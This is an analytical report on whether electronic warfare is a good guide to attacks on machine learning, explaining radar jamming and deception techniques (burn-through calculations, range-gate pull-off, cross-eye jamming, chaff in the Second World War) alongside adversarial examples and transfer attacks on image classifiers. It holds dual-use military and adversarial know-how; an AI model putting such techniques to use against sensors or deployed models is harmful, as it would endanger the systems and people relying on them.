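# Engineered and Learned Failure Modes: How Far Electronic Warfare Is a Guide to Attacks on Machine Learning

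## The comparison with electronic warfare and the argument against it

Electronic warfare is the military contest over radio waves. One side uses radar and radio to find targets, guide weapons and pass messages, and the other side tries to make those devices fail. It grew into a large enterprise during the Second World War. Armed forces now field software that learns from examples, for instance to recognise a vehicle in a drone's video. Researchers have shown that small deliberate changes to an input can make such software give wrong answers. Military writers often treat attacks on this software as a continuation of electronic warfare.

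Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) make the comparison carefully in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from RAND, a research organisation that advises the US Department of Defense. They propose the American experience of electronic warfare in the Second World War as a "reasonable reference point" for thinking about AI that may prove fragile in the field. Radar and the devices built to defeat it evolved quickly on both sides. The researchers conclude that it is important to quickly recognise when the enemy has defeated a device, withdraw it and issue something new. They connect this to the "OODA loop", the military theorist John Boyd's model of combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They expect both sides to fail, probably often, and the side that reacts faster to gain the advantage.

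This history is somewhat reassuring, because the US military has adopted technology before that it knew an enemy could defeat. Zhang and colleagues add that most responses to attacks on AI can be software patches, and that once an attack is detected it is often trivial to update the model against "that specific example", though such an update may not stop other attacks. They also judged many attacks on military AI impractical to mount, so they were not using the history to raise an alarm.

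Other writers use the same history more loosely. The University of Plymouth's *The path towards embracing assured AI use across NATO defence* says that the first tactical use of AI will inevitably lead to the first counter-AI technology, just as digital jamming led to counter-jamming. A 2023 article on the British military site Wavell Room says that large numbers of small changes to an input can "jam" an AI system. C4ISRNET's *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025) also takes its precedent for countermeasures from the Second World War. Breaking Defense's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019) uses wartime codebreaking as the precedent instead, because an enemy who sees enough of a system's inputs and outputs can work out what happens in between. This comparison captures something the radar comparison misses, although ciphers, like radars, are designed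 by people.

### Radar and its countermeasures

A radar transmits a pulse of radio waves and picks up the small part that bounces back. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, *c*, so an echo that arrives after a time *t* comes from a target at distance *R* = *ct*/2, since the pulse travels out and back. An echo that takes 100 microseconds puts the target about 15 kilometres away, and the direction of the antenna gives the bearing. Synthetic aperture radar makes pictures by moving the radar along a path and combining many echoes, so that a small antenna can resolve as much detail as a much larger one. Man-made objects tend to look bright in these pictures because smooth surfaces and right angles reflect strongly.

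A radar echo is faint, and other signals on the same frequency can enter the receiver with it. A *countermeasure* is anything done to make an enemy sensor or weapon fail. The two classic kinds used against radar are suppression, which drowns the echo in noise, and deception, which supplies a false echo. A *counter-countermeasure* is a change to the sensor or weapon that restores its function. Popular Science's *BAE Systems Wants To Defeat Jammers With Thinking Machines* gives two simple examples for a radio link, which are increasing the signal's power and moving to a part of the spectrum that is still open.

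The result can be called an *engineered failure mode*, a way of failing that follows from physics or from a design that people specified. Somebody chose the receiver's frequency band and its rule for declaring a target. Receivers that detect enemy radars traditionally work the same way. According to ADBR, an Australian defence magazine, such a system recognises a particular radar because a person has specified how.

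### Networks, adversarial examples and transfer

A neural network is a large calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that set how strongly each part of the calculation influences the next. Before training, its answers are useless. To train it, developers feed in an example whose right answer they know, measure the error, compute how a slight change in each parameter would alter that error, and slightly adjust every parameter in the direction that reduces it. They repeat this many times over the whole collection of examples. Developers can therefore train a network to recognize tanks by supplying hundreds of pictures of tanks, without writing a description of what a tank looks like.

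The result is a set of *features*, properties of the input that the model has learned to represent and use. In *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers, Lohn (2020) stresses that nothing in the training procedure separates the patterns developers want from those they don't. The same change has happened in radio engineering. *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (2019) describes receivers that learn from raw data "rather than hand-engineered features". A *learned failure mode* is a way of failing that results from what a model learned in training.

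An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered to make a model misclassify it, although its true class has not changed. Lohn made one from a photograph of Healy Hall, a building at Georgetown University. A common image classifier labelled the original a castle with 85.8 per cent confidence, which was reasonable because it had no category for universities. Lohn's program then made many tiny changes to the pixels, and the classifier labelled the new picture a triceratops with 99.9 per cent confidence. The two pictures look identical to a person. Each version of the attack took at most 20 lines of code and ran in about a second. The attack uses the same arithmetic as training, but changes the input and keeps the parameters fixed.

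Lohn had an exact copy of the classifier, so this is a *white-box attack*, one made with full knowledge of the target model. Lohn compares the situation to recovering a crashed spy drone and using it to design camouflage against others of its type. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker has no access to the model's internals, but can train or obtain a *surrogate model* to stand in for the target. The attacker builds the adversarial example on the surrogate and then tries it on the target. If it works there too, it has *transferred*. Real attackers will usually have partial knowledge of the target model.

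### The objection, and who holds which part of it

The objection to the comparison accepts that both contests involve trickery and repair. It concerns the kind of weakness that each side exploits.

1. Jamming exploits known physics and a design that people specified.
2. Engineers can therefore find the cause of a failure and derive a fix from it.
3. Adversarial examples exploit features that a network learned and nobody specified.
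4. These attacks transfer, so the attacker need not hold the target.
5. A contest over machine learning is therefore less manageable than electronic warfare was.

No single author seems to have published this argument whole. Its parts are scattered among people who were asking other questions.

Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, comes nearest to making this argument. Kwik writes that every countermeasure exploits some weakness. Smokescreens work because laser-guided bombs need a line of sight, and jamming works because drones rely on communication signals. Countermeasures designed for AI exploit its reliance on data. A model may work in the heaviest snowstorm and then fail because of a bumper sticker, and the patterns that cause such errors can be entirely unintuitive to people. The attacker can place the pattern in the environment without touching the system. These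 points cover steps 1 and 3 and part of step 4. But Kwik, a lawyer, draws the contrast to work out which side bears an attacker's duties under the laws of war.

The RAND report, which draws the comparison, also supports Step 1. Zhang and colleagues note that a transmitter that plants noise or false objects in a radar picture exploits the principles of the radar "rather than exploiting AI/ML models", and it can fool human analysts as well as software. The objection depends on this distinction. However, a design is "specified" if somebody knows it, even if the enemy does not. Popular Science reports that many systems keep a "war reserve" mode, a type of signal that opponents may never have seen, and an engineer repairing a jammed radar knows the radar far better than the jammer does.

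Step 2 is an inference from step 1, and it is partly a historical claim. A fault in a fully specified machine can still take a long time to find. Only the record of failures in electronic warfare can settle whether its engineers understood them as well as is assumed in the objection.

Step 3 has the most advocates. *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* (Waltzman and Szayna, 2019) states it most directly, arguing that operators may know what developers programmed a system to learn but cannot be sure what it did learn, so nobody can remove the vulnerability completely. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), which reports on a workshop of specialists from industry, universities, law and government, attributes the weaknesses to a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm that is hard to predict before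 training has finished. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes the inner workings of AI systems as uninterpretable to humans, but acknowledges that those of humans are too.

The lack of a specification can't be what makes a network's failures hard to repair. Nobody specified how radio waves behave either, yet physicists worked it out and engineers built on the result. The objection needs the stronger premise that nobody can work out after training what a network has learned, or at least not well enough to predict its failures. Waltzman and Szayna do not quite hold this. They ask for research towards a theory of these vulnerabilities and for formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system has some key property. These requests would make little sense if they thought the ignorance was permanent.

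The evidence for step 4 is old and fairly solid. Popular Science's *Fooling the machine* recounts an early experiment by researchers from Pennsylvania State University, Google and the US Army Research Laboratory. By altering images by about four per cent, they fooled a network 97 per cent of the time, and nearly 85 per cent of the time when they did not know how it processed the images. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reports that a team at the US Army Cyber Institute has demonstrated transfer in many instances. Transfer also has limits. Lohn expects the doctored image of Healy Hall to fool many other classifiers, but says it would be harder to make them all label it "triceratops". Musser and colleagues point out that where an organisation keeps retraining its model, or tunes a separate copy on each device, an attack or a defence may not carry over from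 one version to the next.

The transfer of attacks between models may also be a weaker distinction between the two contests than it seems. A jammer's crew doesn't need to own the radar, because the radar's pulses reveal its frequency and timing to anyone with a receiver. But the crew measures the target's own signal, while the author of a transferred attack can learn from a different model, perhaps before the target has ever operated. Keeping a machine learning system secret and switched off may therefore protect it less than it would protect a radar.

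Several sources are pessimistic about step 5. Lohn wrote in 2020 that defenders "appear to be losing". *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, published by CSET, the Georgetown research centre where Lohn works, warns that machine learning may open a dangerous new chapter in the contest between hackers and defenders instead of ending it. A CSET notice raises the prospect of an "interminable battle" over military AI. None of these sources is assessing radar, however. Lohn and the workshop find AI harder to fix than ordinary software, where a developer can often remove a flaw with a patch. That may well be right, but the radar engineers of the 1940s had to rebuild hardware. Lohn's own closest parallel is also a flaw in computer hardware, which is notoriously hard to repair. Lohn is one of the seven people who signed the RAND report, so one can evidently think that defenders are losing and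 still find the history of electronic warfare a useful guide.

### Five tests of a manageable contest

"Less manageable" is too vague to argue about without a definition. In this report, a contest is manageable to the extent that each side can notice an attack, diagnose it, repair the fault, test the repair and anticipate the next move. Some of these may be easy in a given contest and others hard.

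A side passes the test of noticing if it learns, in time to respond, that the enemy is making its device fail. Heavy noise on a radar screen is easy to notice, but a good false echo looks like a real one. Attacks on learned systems may usually be hard to notice too. Waltzman and Szayna observe that the classical definition of a security breach involves unauthorised access, and an attacker who shows a camera a misleading object has accessed nothing. In The Cipher Brief's *Counter-AI May Be the Most Important AI Battlefront*, a former CIA official says that a manipulated system still works normally most of the time.

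Diagnosis means finding the cause of a failure and telling an attack from a malfunction or an ordinary mistake. Musser and colleagues doubt that this boundary always exists, since someone who wears sunglasses in front of a face-recognition camera may be attacking the system or may just be shading their eyes. RAND's lesson about speed depends on diagnosis, because a side that can't tell what went wrong can withdraw a device quickly and still have nothing better to issue.

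Much of the apparent disagreement in this literature comes from confusing two kinds of repair, blocking one known attack and removing the weakness behind it. Zhang and colleagues have the first in mind when they describe an update as "trivial". Musser and colleagues say the second may require expensive retraining, may lower the model's accuracy on normal inputs, and may not be feasible at all. Lohn illustrates the difference with a defence that may hold against attackers who limit the average change per pixel but fail against those who limit the largest change to any one pixel.

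Engineers test a repair to find out whether it works before the enemy does. With a radar, physics reduces what they have to test, because they can calculate how strong a given jammer will appear in the receiver. The workshop's participants found it difficult to test a learned classifier on the full range of possible inputs, so a model that passes every trial may still fail on an input nobody tried.

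Anticipation means foreseeing the enemy's next move well enough to prepare for it. War reserve modes exist to prevent this, so anticipation was never fully possible in electronic warfare. In machine learning, it is difficult partly because of speed. Lohn judges that attackers can generally move faster than defenders, and that retraining a model costs more than finding a new attack on it. Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, points to an older cause, which is that the developers of these learning methods did not design them to compete with intelligent opponents.

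## How jamming works and how a radar designer calculates a fix

Noise jamming is the easiest case for checking whether engineers can derive a fix from the cause of a radar's failure. An aircraft carries a transmitter that sends noise on the radar's frequency. The radar's ability to detect the aircraft then depends mostly on how strong the noise is compared with the echo, and an engineer can calculate both strengths.

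### The jamming-to-signal ratio

The *jamming-to-signal ratio* (J/S) is the jammer's power in the radar receiver divided by the power of the target's echo. The Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division's *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook* (2012) derives it by following each signal along its path.

The radar transmits a power Pt. If it radiated equally in all directions, this power would cover a sphere with an area of 4πR² by the time it had travelled a distance R. A radar antenna concentrates the power towards the target by a factor Gt, the antenna's gain, so each square metre at the target receives Pt·Gt/(4πR²). The target then scatters some of it. Engineers express how much with the *radar cross-section*, σ, the area that would produce the same echo if it caught the incoming power and scattered it evenly in all directions. On the way back the power spreads over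 a second sphere, so the echo reaches the radar with a strength per square metre of

Pt·Gt·σ / (4πR²)²

The jammer's signal makes only the return journey. If the jammer transmits a power Pj through an antenna whose gain towards the radar is Gj, its signal arrives with a strength per square metre of

Pj·Gj / (4πR²)

The same antenna collects both signals from the same direction, so its size makes no difference to their ratio, and neither does the wavelength. Dividing the jamming by the echo gives

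J/S = 4π·Pj·Gj·R² / (Pt·Gt·σ)

The echo weakens with the fourth power of distance and the jamming only with the square. Doubling the distance leaves a sixteenth of the echo but a quarter of the jamming, so J/S quadruples. A jammer therefore needs very little power at long range. In an example from the Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division, a 10-kilowatt radar is pointed at an aircraft 31 kilometres away. The aircraft's jammer puts out 1 watt, which cable losses reduce to the equivalent of about a third of a watt towards the radar. The jamming in the receiver is still about four times as strong as the echo.

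As the aircraft approaches, the echo grows faster than the jamming and eventually shows through. The *burn-through range* is the distance below which the target's echo is strong enough to be seen through the jamming. To find it, the designer sets J/S equal to the lowest ratio that still hides the target, here called k, and solves for the distance:

R = √( k·Pt·Gt·σ / (4π·Pj·Gj) )

The table gives values for a worked example. Engineers usually state gains in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which every 10 dB is a factor of ten.

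| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Pt | Power of the radar's transmitter | 100 kW |
| Gt | Gain of the radar's antenna | 35 dB, a factor of about 3,160 |
| σ | Radar cross-section of the aircraft | 5 m² |
| Pj | Power of the jammer | 100 W |
| Gj | Gain of the jammer's antenna towards the radar | 10 |
| k | Lowest J/S that hides the aircraft | 10 |

With these numbers, Pt·Gt·σ is about 1.58 billion and 4π·Pj·Gj is about 12,600. Dividing the first by the second, multiplying by ten and taking the square root gives a burn-through range of about 1,120 metres. At 20 kilometres, the jamming is some 3,200 times as strong as the echo. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers the last 1,120 metres in four and a half seconds, so a gun or missile crew has almost no time to act on the detection.

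### What it is worth to hop frequency

Building a more powerful radar is an inefficient fix because, according to the formula, burn-through range grows only with the square root of the transmitter's power. Increasing the range tenfold would take a hundred times the power, or 10 megawatts in this example, and the enemy could undo the gain with a bigger jammer.

A cheaper fix depends on the receiver's bandwidth. A radar receiver admits only a narrow range of frequencies, so noise outside that range is wasted. *Spot jamming* concentrates the noise on the radar's frequency. *Barrage jamming* spreads it over a wide band, either to cover several radars or because the jammer's crew is unsure of the frequency. In an example from the Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division, a 500-watt jammer covers 200 megahertz. This comes to 2.5 watts per megahertz, so a receiver 3 megahertz wide admits only 7.5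 of the 500 watts.

A designer can force the enemy to waste power this way. Suppose the radar in the worked example uses *frequency agility*, changing frequency unpredictably from pulse to pulse over a band 100 times as wide as its receiver's bandwidth. A noise jammer then has to cover the whole band, so only a hundredth of its power enters the receiver. The designer can calculate the benefit before anyone builds the new transmitter. Replacing Pj with Pj/100 in the formula multiplies the burn-through range by √100, from about 1.1 kilometres to about 11, so the same aircraft is now visible for about 45 seconds before it arrives.

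The figure of 11 kilometres is uncertain because it depends on two quantities that vary. An aircraft's radar cross-section, σ, changes with the angle from which the radar sees it. The required ratio, k, depends on the jamming technique and on the radar, as the Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division stresses, and some radars switch to special anti-jamming modes when the jamming is too strong. If k were 4 instead of 10, the two ranges would be 0.7 and 7.1 kilometres. The improvement would still be tenfold, because k and σ change both ranges by the same factor. The designer can therefore be much surer of the size of the improvement than of the exact distance at which the target will appear.

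Engineers still run trials. *Electronic Warfare Systems Test and Evaluation* (Masters, 1981), a textbook for the US Naval Test Pilot School, lists the jamming-to-signal ratio and the effectiveness of jamming among the things to measure in flight against simulated threats. Testers know from the calculation what to expect, so a measurement far from the calculated value points to a fault in the equipment or a wrong assumption.

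The tenfold gain depends on the jammer spreading its noise evenly across the band, which is the most vulnerable assumption in the calculation. A *swept* jammer moves its full power quickly across the band, so it disturbs the radar at full strength for part of the time. According to Masters, the radar recovers between sweeps if the jammer doesn't stay on the radar's frequency long enough or return to it often enough. The designer can work out those times with a separate calculation.

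The jammer may also fly on a different aircraft from the one it protects. A stand-off jammer, which stays at a safe distance, usually reaches the radar through the antenna's *sidelobes*, directions beside the main beam in which the antenna is weakly sensitive. Sensitivity there is typically more than 30 dB lower than in the main beam, a factor of over a thousand, so the jammer needs much more power. A known fix is to add a small "guard" antenna that is equally sensitive in all directions. If a signal is stronger in the guard antenna than in the main one, it must have entered through a sidelobe, and the receiver rejects it.

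The formula helps only once someone has recognised the jamming, and weak noise is harder to recognise than heavy noise. The Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division points out that weak noise resembles the noise every receiver produces, and that an operator can mistake it for a problem with the radar.

### Pulling the range gate off its target

A jammer can avoid spreading its power across many frequencies by receiving each pulse and answering on the same frequency, which is how deception usually works. A noise jammer needs to know little more than where the radar is and roughly what frequency it uses. Deception requires far more detailed and current knowledge, because the false echo has to resemble a real one in frequency, pulse length and timing. A *repeater* gets much of this detail by copying the radar's own pulse. Deception also needs much less power than noise jamming, and the victim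 may never notice it.

The classic example is *range-gate pull-off*. Once a tracking radar has locked on to a target, it accepts only signals that arrive within a short window of time around the target's echo. This window is the *range gate*. It keeps out noise and stray jamming pulses, so the attack exploits a feature that partly exists to resist jamming. It proceeds as follows:

1. The jammer copies the radar's pulse and sends back an amplified version that coincides with the aircraft's real echo.
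2. The jammer raises the power of the copy. The receiver automatically lowers its sensitivity to avoid overload, and the real echo sinks into the noise.
3. The jammer delays each copy a little more than the one before. The gate follows the strongest signal, so it moves away from the aircraft. Every additional microsecond of delay moves the false target 150 metres further out.
4. The jammer switches off. The gate now contains nothing but noise, and the radar has to search for the aircraft again. If it succeeds, the jammer starts over.

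*Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (Calatrava, Tang and Closas, 2025) describes the simplest version, in which the false range equals the true range plus v·(t − t₀). Here t₀ is when the attack begins and v is the speed at which the jammer drags the gate away.

This failure occurs because the gate is designed to follow the strongest signal. The real echo bounces off the aircraft immediately, while a repeater has to receive the pulse, amplify it and send it out, so its copy arrives slightly late. A delay of 100 nanoseconds makes the copy appear 15 metres behind the aircraft. *Leading-edge tracking* fixes the failure by using only the front edge of the returning pulse, which belongs to the real echo. RF Cafe's *NEETS Module 18*, a US Navy training text, describes a simple circuit for this called a differentiator, which responds to sudden changes in a signal and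 so lets through only the leading edge of a long block of signal. The same circuit can exclude reflections from just behind the target, such as those from chaff, the strips of reflecting material that aircraft drop.

The enemy can counter leading-edge tracking too if the radar sends its pulses at a constant interval. The jammer predicts when the next pulse is due, transmits a false echo before the real one, and pulls the gate inwards, so the radar follows the false target. The constant interval is another design choice, and the designer can prevent this attack by varying the time between pulses at random. Calatrava and colleagues report that pull-in is considered less practical because many modern radars vary their timing or their frequency. They note that ordinary pull-off still works against such radars. A repeater copies whatever frequency it receives, so frequency agility, which gave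 a factor of ten against noise, helps little here.

Another check uses the Doppler effect, the change in frequency of an echo from a moving target. For a target receding at speed v, the change is 2v/λ, where λ is the wavelength. A false target that moves away at 300 metres per second should therefore show a shift of 20 kilohertz on a radar with a wavelength of 3 centimetres. If a jammer delays its copies without shifting their frequency, the false target's motion and Doppler shift do not match. Masters lists comparing the two as a counter-countermeasure. A jammer can counter this check by changing the delay and the frequency together, in proportion.

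Advances in electronics have repeatedly given radars and jammers new ways to counter each other. In the 1970s radars began to combine many pulses while tracking their exact phase, which is each wave's position in its cycle. Calatrava and colleagues explain that the repeaters of the time could not exploit this processing, and that this limitation led to *digital radio frequency memory* in the 1990s. A jammer with such a memory stores a pulse digitally and replays it almost perfectly, with whatever delay and frequency shift its operator wants.

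The current fix is *pulse diversity*. The radar alters some property of each pulse according to a secret pattern, so a jammer that replays an earlier pulse sends back the wrong pattern. A faster jammer can copy a slice of the present pulse and repeat it at once, so designers also vary the pattern within each pulse. But random variation makes it harder for the radar to combine its own echoes, and produces spurious peaks beside the real target. Mathematical methods that suppress those peaks take a lot of computing, while orderly codes take less but are easier to predict.

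Pull-off has changed little, and the survey concludes that the principles behind deception have mostly stayed the same while the equipment has improved. It also describes white-box and black-box versions of pull-off, which correspond closely to white-box and black-box attacks on learned models. The black-box jammer adjusts how it drags the gate based on how often it succeeds, so an attacker doesn't always need to know the radar's design to exploit an engineered weakness. Knowing the design lets the defender see which of the radar's rules the attacker is exploiting.

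### From conical scanning to monopulse

A tracking radar also has to measure direction accurately, and an older way to do this is *conical scanning*. The antenna points its beam slightly to one side of the direction it is tracking and rotates the beam around that direction. If the target lies exactly on the axis, the echo has a constant strength. If it lies off the axis, the echo strengthens each time the beam swings towards it and weakens each time the beam swings away. The strength of the echo then varies as

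S·(1 + m·cos ωt)

where S is its average strength, ω is the rate of rotation and m grows with the distance off the axis. The moment at which the echo peaks tells the radar which way to turn.

The aircraft can observe the same rise and fall in the pulses that reach it. An *inverse-gain* jammer sends the pulses back with the pattern reversed, strong when the beam points away and weak when it points at the aircraft. Its signal varies as J·(1 − m·cos ωt). If the two strengths simply add, the radar receives

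(S + J) + (S − J)·m·cos ωt

When J is greater than S, the second term changes sign and the radar turns away from the target. Masters notes that setting the jammer's gain this precisely is hard, so practical versions just switch on and off in time with the scan. The resulting error signal is still the reverse of the true one.

The weakness comes from measuring direction over a period of time with a scan that the target can observe. One fix is to hide the scan by keeping the transmitting beam still and scanning only with the receiving antenna, so that the pulses reaching the aircraft no longer rise and fall. The jammer then has to guess the scan rate. It can vary its signal strength at a frequency that sweeps through the likely rates, disturbing the radar whenever it passes the right one. The jammer may also need to sweep at first against a radar that scans openly. The Naval Air Warfare Center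 Weapons Division observes that an aircraft held exactly in the centre of the scan receives no variation to copy. Sweeping can push the radar just far enough off centre for the jammer to detect the scan rate.

*Monopulse* goes further and removes the measurement over time. The radar compares the same returning pulse in several beams simultaneously. For two beams that point slightly left and slightly right and receive strengths A and B, the direction depends on

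(A − B) / (A + B)

If a jammer on the target makes its signal ten times stronger, A and B both grow tenfold and the fraction stays the same. Varying the strength from pulse to pulse in any pattern therefore achieves nothing. Few repairs in electronic warfare are this clean, because the designer can see from the algebra that it defeats every attack that works only by changing the strength of a signal from a single point, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Strong jamming may even help the radar's side, because some missiles can steer towards the jammer.

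### Why monopulse is still open to cross-eye jamming

The algebra also suggests a way around monopulse. Changing a signal that comes from one point does not affect the fraction, so the jammer can transmit from two points instead. *Cross-eye jamming* uses a pair of antennas set apart on the aircraft, for instance on the wingtips. They transmit signals of nearly equal strength and opposite phase, so that the peaks of one wave meet the troughs of the other.

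A monopulse radar that receives two signals at once reports something like a weighted average of their directions. Suppose that, seen from the radar, the two antennas lie at angles +θ and −θ from the middle of the aircraft, and that their signals have amplitudes 1 and a. If the waves are in step, the average is θ·(1 − a)/(1 + a), which lies between the antennas. If they are exactly out of step, the amplitude a counts as negative, and the average becomes

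θ·(1 + a)/(1 − a)

The closer a is to 1, the larger this gets, and the radar points at a place well outside the aircraft. The same thing happens naturally, though less severely, when reflections from different parts of an aircraft interfere. Radar engineers call this *glint*. For any difference in phase φ, du Plessis, Odendaal and Joubert (2010), in *Experimental Simulation of Retrodirective Cross-Eye Jamming*, give the standard factor by which the jammer multiplies θ, called the cross-eye gain:

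(1 − a²) / (1 + a² + 2a·cos φ)

If the antennas are 10 metres apart, a is 0.9 and φ is exactly 180 degrees, the gain is 19 and the aircraft appears 95 metres to one side of its true position. A phase error of only 10 degrees reduces the gain to about 5 and the displacement to about 25 metres. The signals also nearly cancel each other at the radar. With perfect phase, only 1 per cent of the power of a single antenna is left, and this has to overwhelm the aircraft's real echo. In later work on jammers with several pairs of antennas, du Plessis names these two problems, the tight tolerances and the high jamming-to-signal ratio required, as the main obstacles to a practical system.

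Designers usually meet the tolerances with a *retrodirective* jammer. Each antenna receives the radar's pulse and passes it across the aircraft for the other antenna to transmit. The two signals then travel the same path in opposite directions, so their phases stay matched as the aircraft turns.

For a long time engineers underestimated this attack. Masters wrote in 1981 that cross-eye was only marginally effective against monopulse, and engineers widely accepted that the error could not exceed about 60 per cent of the radar's beam width. Du Plessis and colleagues tested the theory in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves. They placed two radar antennas 70 millimetres apart and two jammer antennas 550 millimetres apart, 6.3 metres away. Because a strong jammer tends to pick up its own output and oscillate, they measured each direction through the jammer separately and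 added the results. The measurements agreed closely with a more exact analysis they had published the year before, which accounts for the retrodirective design. When the cross-eye gain was large, the radar's indicated error did not reach zero anywhere in its main beam. The tracker would then have no direction in which to settle, so a jammer of this kind could in principle break the radar's lock.

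The experiment used laboratory equipment in place of a complete jammer. *The practical implementation of a retrodirective cross-eye jammer* (2022), a master's dissertation from the University of Pretoria, describes a working jammer built with software-defined radio. The jammer produced large errors whichever way its antennas were turned, and these were close to the errors the exact analysis predicts. The small deviations probably came from interaction between the radar's own antennas.

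This episode provides evidence both for and against the objection. The physics was known and people had specified both the radar and the jammer, yet the accepted calculation was wrong in the conditions that mattered most. *A comprehensive investigation of retrodirective cross-eye jamming* (Du Plessis, 2010) concludes that the traditional analyses were too conservative, so practical jammers are easier to build than most engineers had believed. But the error came from simplifications that somebody could identify and remove. The corrected theory is also a formula, and it predicted how the later jammer behaved.

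Du Plessis and colleagues found that, under the corrected theory, cross-eye jamming causes no error in a radar that transmits and receives with the same beam, and that an ordinary conical-scan radar would track the jammer perfectly. Cross-eye had generally been thought to affect all radars. Monopulse, which fixed the weakness that inverse-gain jammers exploited, therefore introduced a weakness that the older radars did not have.

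Besides cross-eye, a jammer can get around monopulse by exploiting polarisation, the direction in which a radio wave's electric field vibrates. A radar is designed to receive echoes that mostly have the polarisation it sent. Every real antenna also responds a little to waves polarised at right angles, and its beam pattern for those waves is different. A strong signal with the wrong polarisation can therefore cause an error in angle. Mosoma and du Plessis, in *Modelling Cross-polarisation Patterns of Axially-symmetrical Monopulse Antennas for Cross-polarisation Jamming Analysis*, observe that most radar systems do not account for the case in which such a signal dominates. This response is an unintended result of the antenna's shape, and engineers who look for it can model it.

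## What the engineers of electronic warfare did not know

The formulas for jamming depend on the power and antenna gain of both the radar and the jammer. Designers on both sides knew the physics, but a radar designer knew only the radar's values and had to estimate the jammer's, while the jammer's designer had the opposite problem. The objection's first step, that jamming exploits known physics and a design that people specified, is therefore true of the two sides taken together but may be false of either one alone. Engineers often could not work out a repair until they had learned the missing facts from intelligence, a captured machine or a run of losses.

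Window was the British code word for chaff, which at the time meant strips of metal foil. It is a good test of this because Britain and Germany both understood it long before either used it.

### Foil strips and the Würzburg radar

A radio wave drives electrons back and forth along any piece of metal it hits. If the metal is half a wavelength long, this movement resonates and the metal returns a much stronger echo than its size would suggest. The Würzburg radar, which Germany used to aim anti-aircraft guns and guide night fighters, worked at a wavelength of 53.5 centimetres. Half of that is 26.75 centimetres, and the British settled on strips 27 centimetres long and 2 centimetres wide.

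Physics limits how a radar can tell an aircraft from foil strips. A noise jammer loses its advantage as the aircraft gets close, but the echoes from the aircraft and the strips both weaken with the fourth power of distance. A bomber therefore does not stand out more from a given cluster of strips as it approaches. A more powerful transmitter strengthens both echoes equally. The designer has to use a wavelength that the strips reflect poorly, or find some other difference between foil and an aircraft. Speed is the obvious candidate, because foil loses the aircraft's forward motion almost immediately and then drifts with the wind.

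Anyone who knew a radar's wavelength could calculate the length of the strips, and a receiver could measure the wavelength from the radar's signals. British aircraft had intercepted Würzburg signals by the spring of 1941, and in February 1942 paratroopers brought back parts of a Würzburg from Bruneval on the French coast. The Lichtenstein, a smaller radar carried by night fighters, took longer to identify. The RAF officer O'Dell recounts in *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute* that British listeners picked up unexplained signals at 490 megahertz. They could not tie these to night fighters until a Wellington bomber carrying receivers joined a raid on Frankfurt in 1942. The signals grew stronger until a night fighter attacked the Wellington. In May 1943 a German crew defected to Scotland in an aircraft carrying a Lichtenstein, and the British confirmed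 that Window would work against the radar.

A frequency of 490 megahertz corresponds to a wavelength of 61 centimetres, so the ideal strip for the Lichtenstein would have been 30.5 centimetres long. The 27-centimetre strip was about a tenth too short. But the resonance is not sharp, especially in strips this wide, so a single length degraded both radars.

### Why both sides held it back

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Operation Gomorrah* (2007), the RAF had tested Window and had it ready by early 1942, but left it unused for more than a year because the government feared that the German air force would copy it and blind Britain's own radars. Arthur Harris, who commanded the British bombers, thought it foolish to assume that an equally advanced industrial country had not had the same idea.

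Harris was right. *Düppel considerations*, named after the German code word for the strips, summarises a wartime German timetable. German specialists were discussing the threat by January 1942. In October 1942 a section of the air ministry called for immediate action, and in January 1943 the test establishment at Werneuchen pointed to the Doppler effect as a way to distinguish aircraft from foil. The Germans had thus worked out a remedy from the physics six months before anyone attacked them with Window. The first demonstration in the timetable was on 10 August 1943, more than two weeks after the attack.

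O'Dell blames Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe. When Göring saw the results of German trials in 1942, he forbade further experiments, even on countermeasures, in case the secret leaked to Britain. The ban apparently did not stop all the work, since officials were still commissioning and reporting on it that winter, but it may have limited it to paper studies. The British, by contrast, modified their own radars to limit the effect of foil before Churchill authorised its use. German engineers understood the physics and knew the Würzburg's design, but their commanders did not let them prepare.

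### Hamburg and the German recovery

On the night of 24 July 1943, by O'Dell's figures, 746 bombers on their way to Hamburg began to release 92 million strips, which returned echoes like those of 11,000 aircraft. German searchlights swung aimlessly, and ground controllers could not direct their fighters. The RAF lost 1.5 per cent of the force, compared with 7.2 per cent on a raid against the same city in similar weather a year earlier.

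The Germans easily noticed and diagnosed this attack, since their scientists recognised the strips at once. They recovered first by changing tactics. Until then, a controller had used precise radar plots to guide one fighter to one bomber. Controllers now broadcast a running commentary on the position of the whole bomber stream, which the foil marked out on their screens. The fighters flew into the stream and searched by eye. British losses on the next three raids against Hamburg, all within ten days, rose to 2.2, 3.6 and 4.1 per cent. They reached 7 per cent at Peenemünde on 17 August, less than four weeks after the first attack. The Germans had done this mostly without repairing their radars.

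The Germans then fitted their night fighters with a new radar, the Lichtenstein SN-2, which worked because it used frequencies that the strips did not affect. By early 1944 most night fighters carried it. The British did not know that SN-2 existed, or that German fighters had receivers that detected the bombers' own navigation and tail-warning radars. Average losses over Germany rose from 4.1 per cent in November 1943 to 6.3 per cent in January, and the British lost 95 of 795 bombers in a raid on Nuremberg at the end of March. They could tell from these losses that something was wrong, but not which device was causing it.

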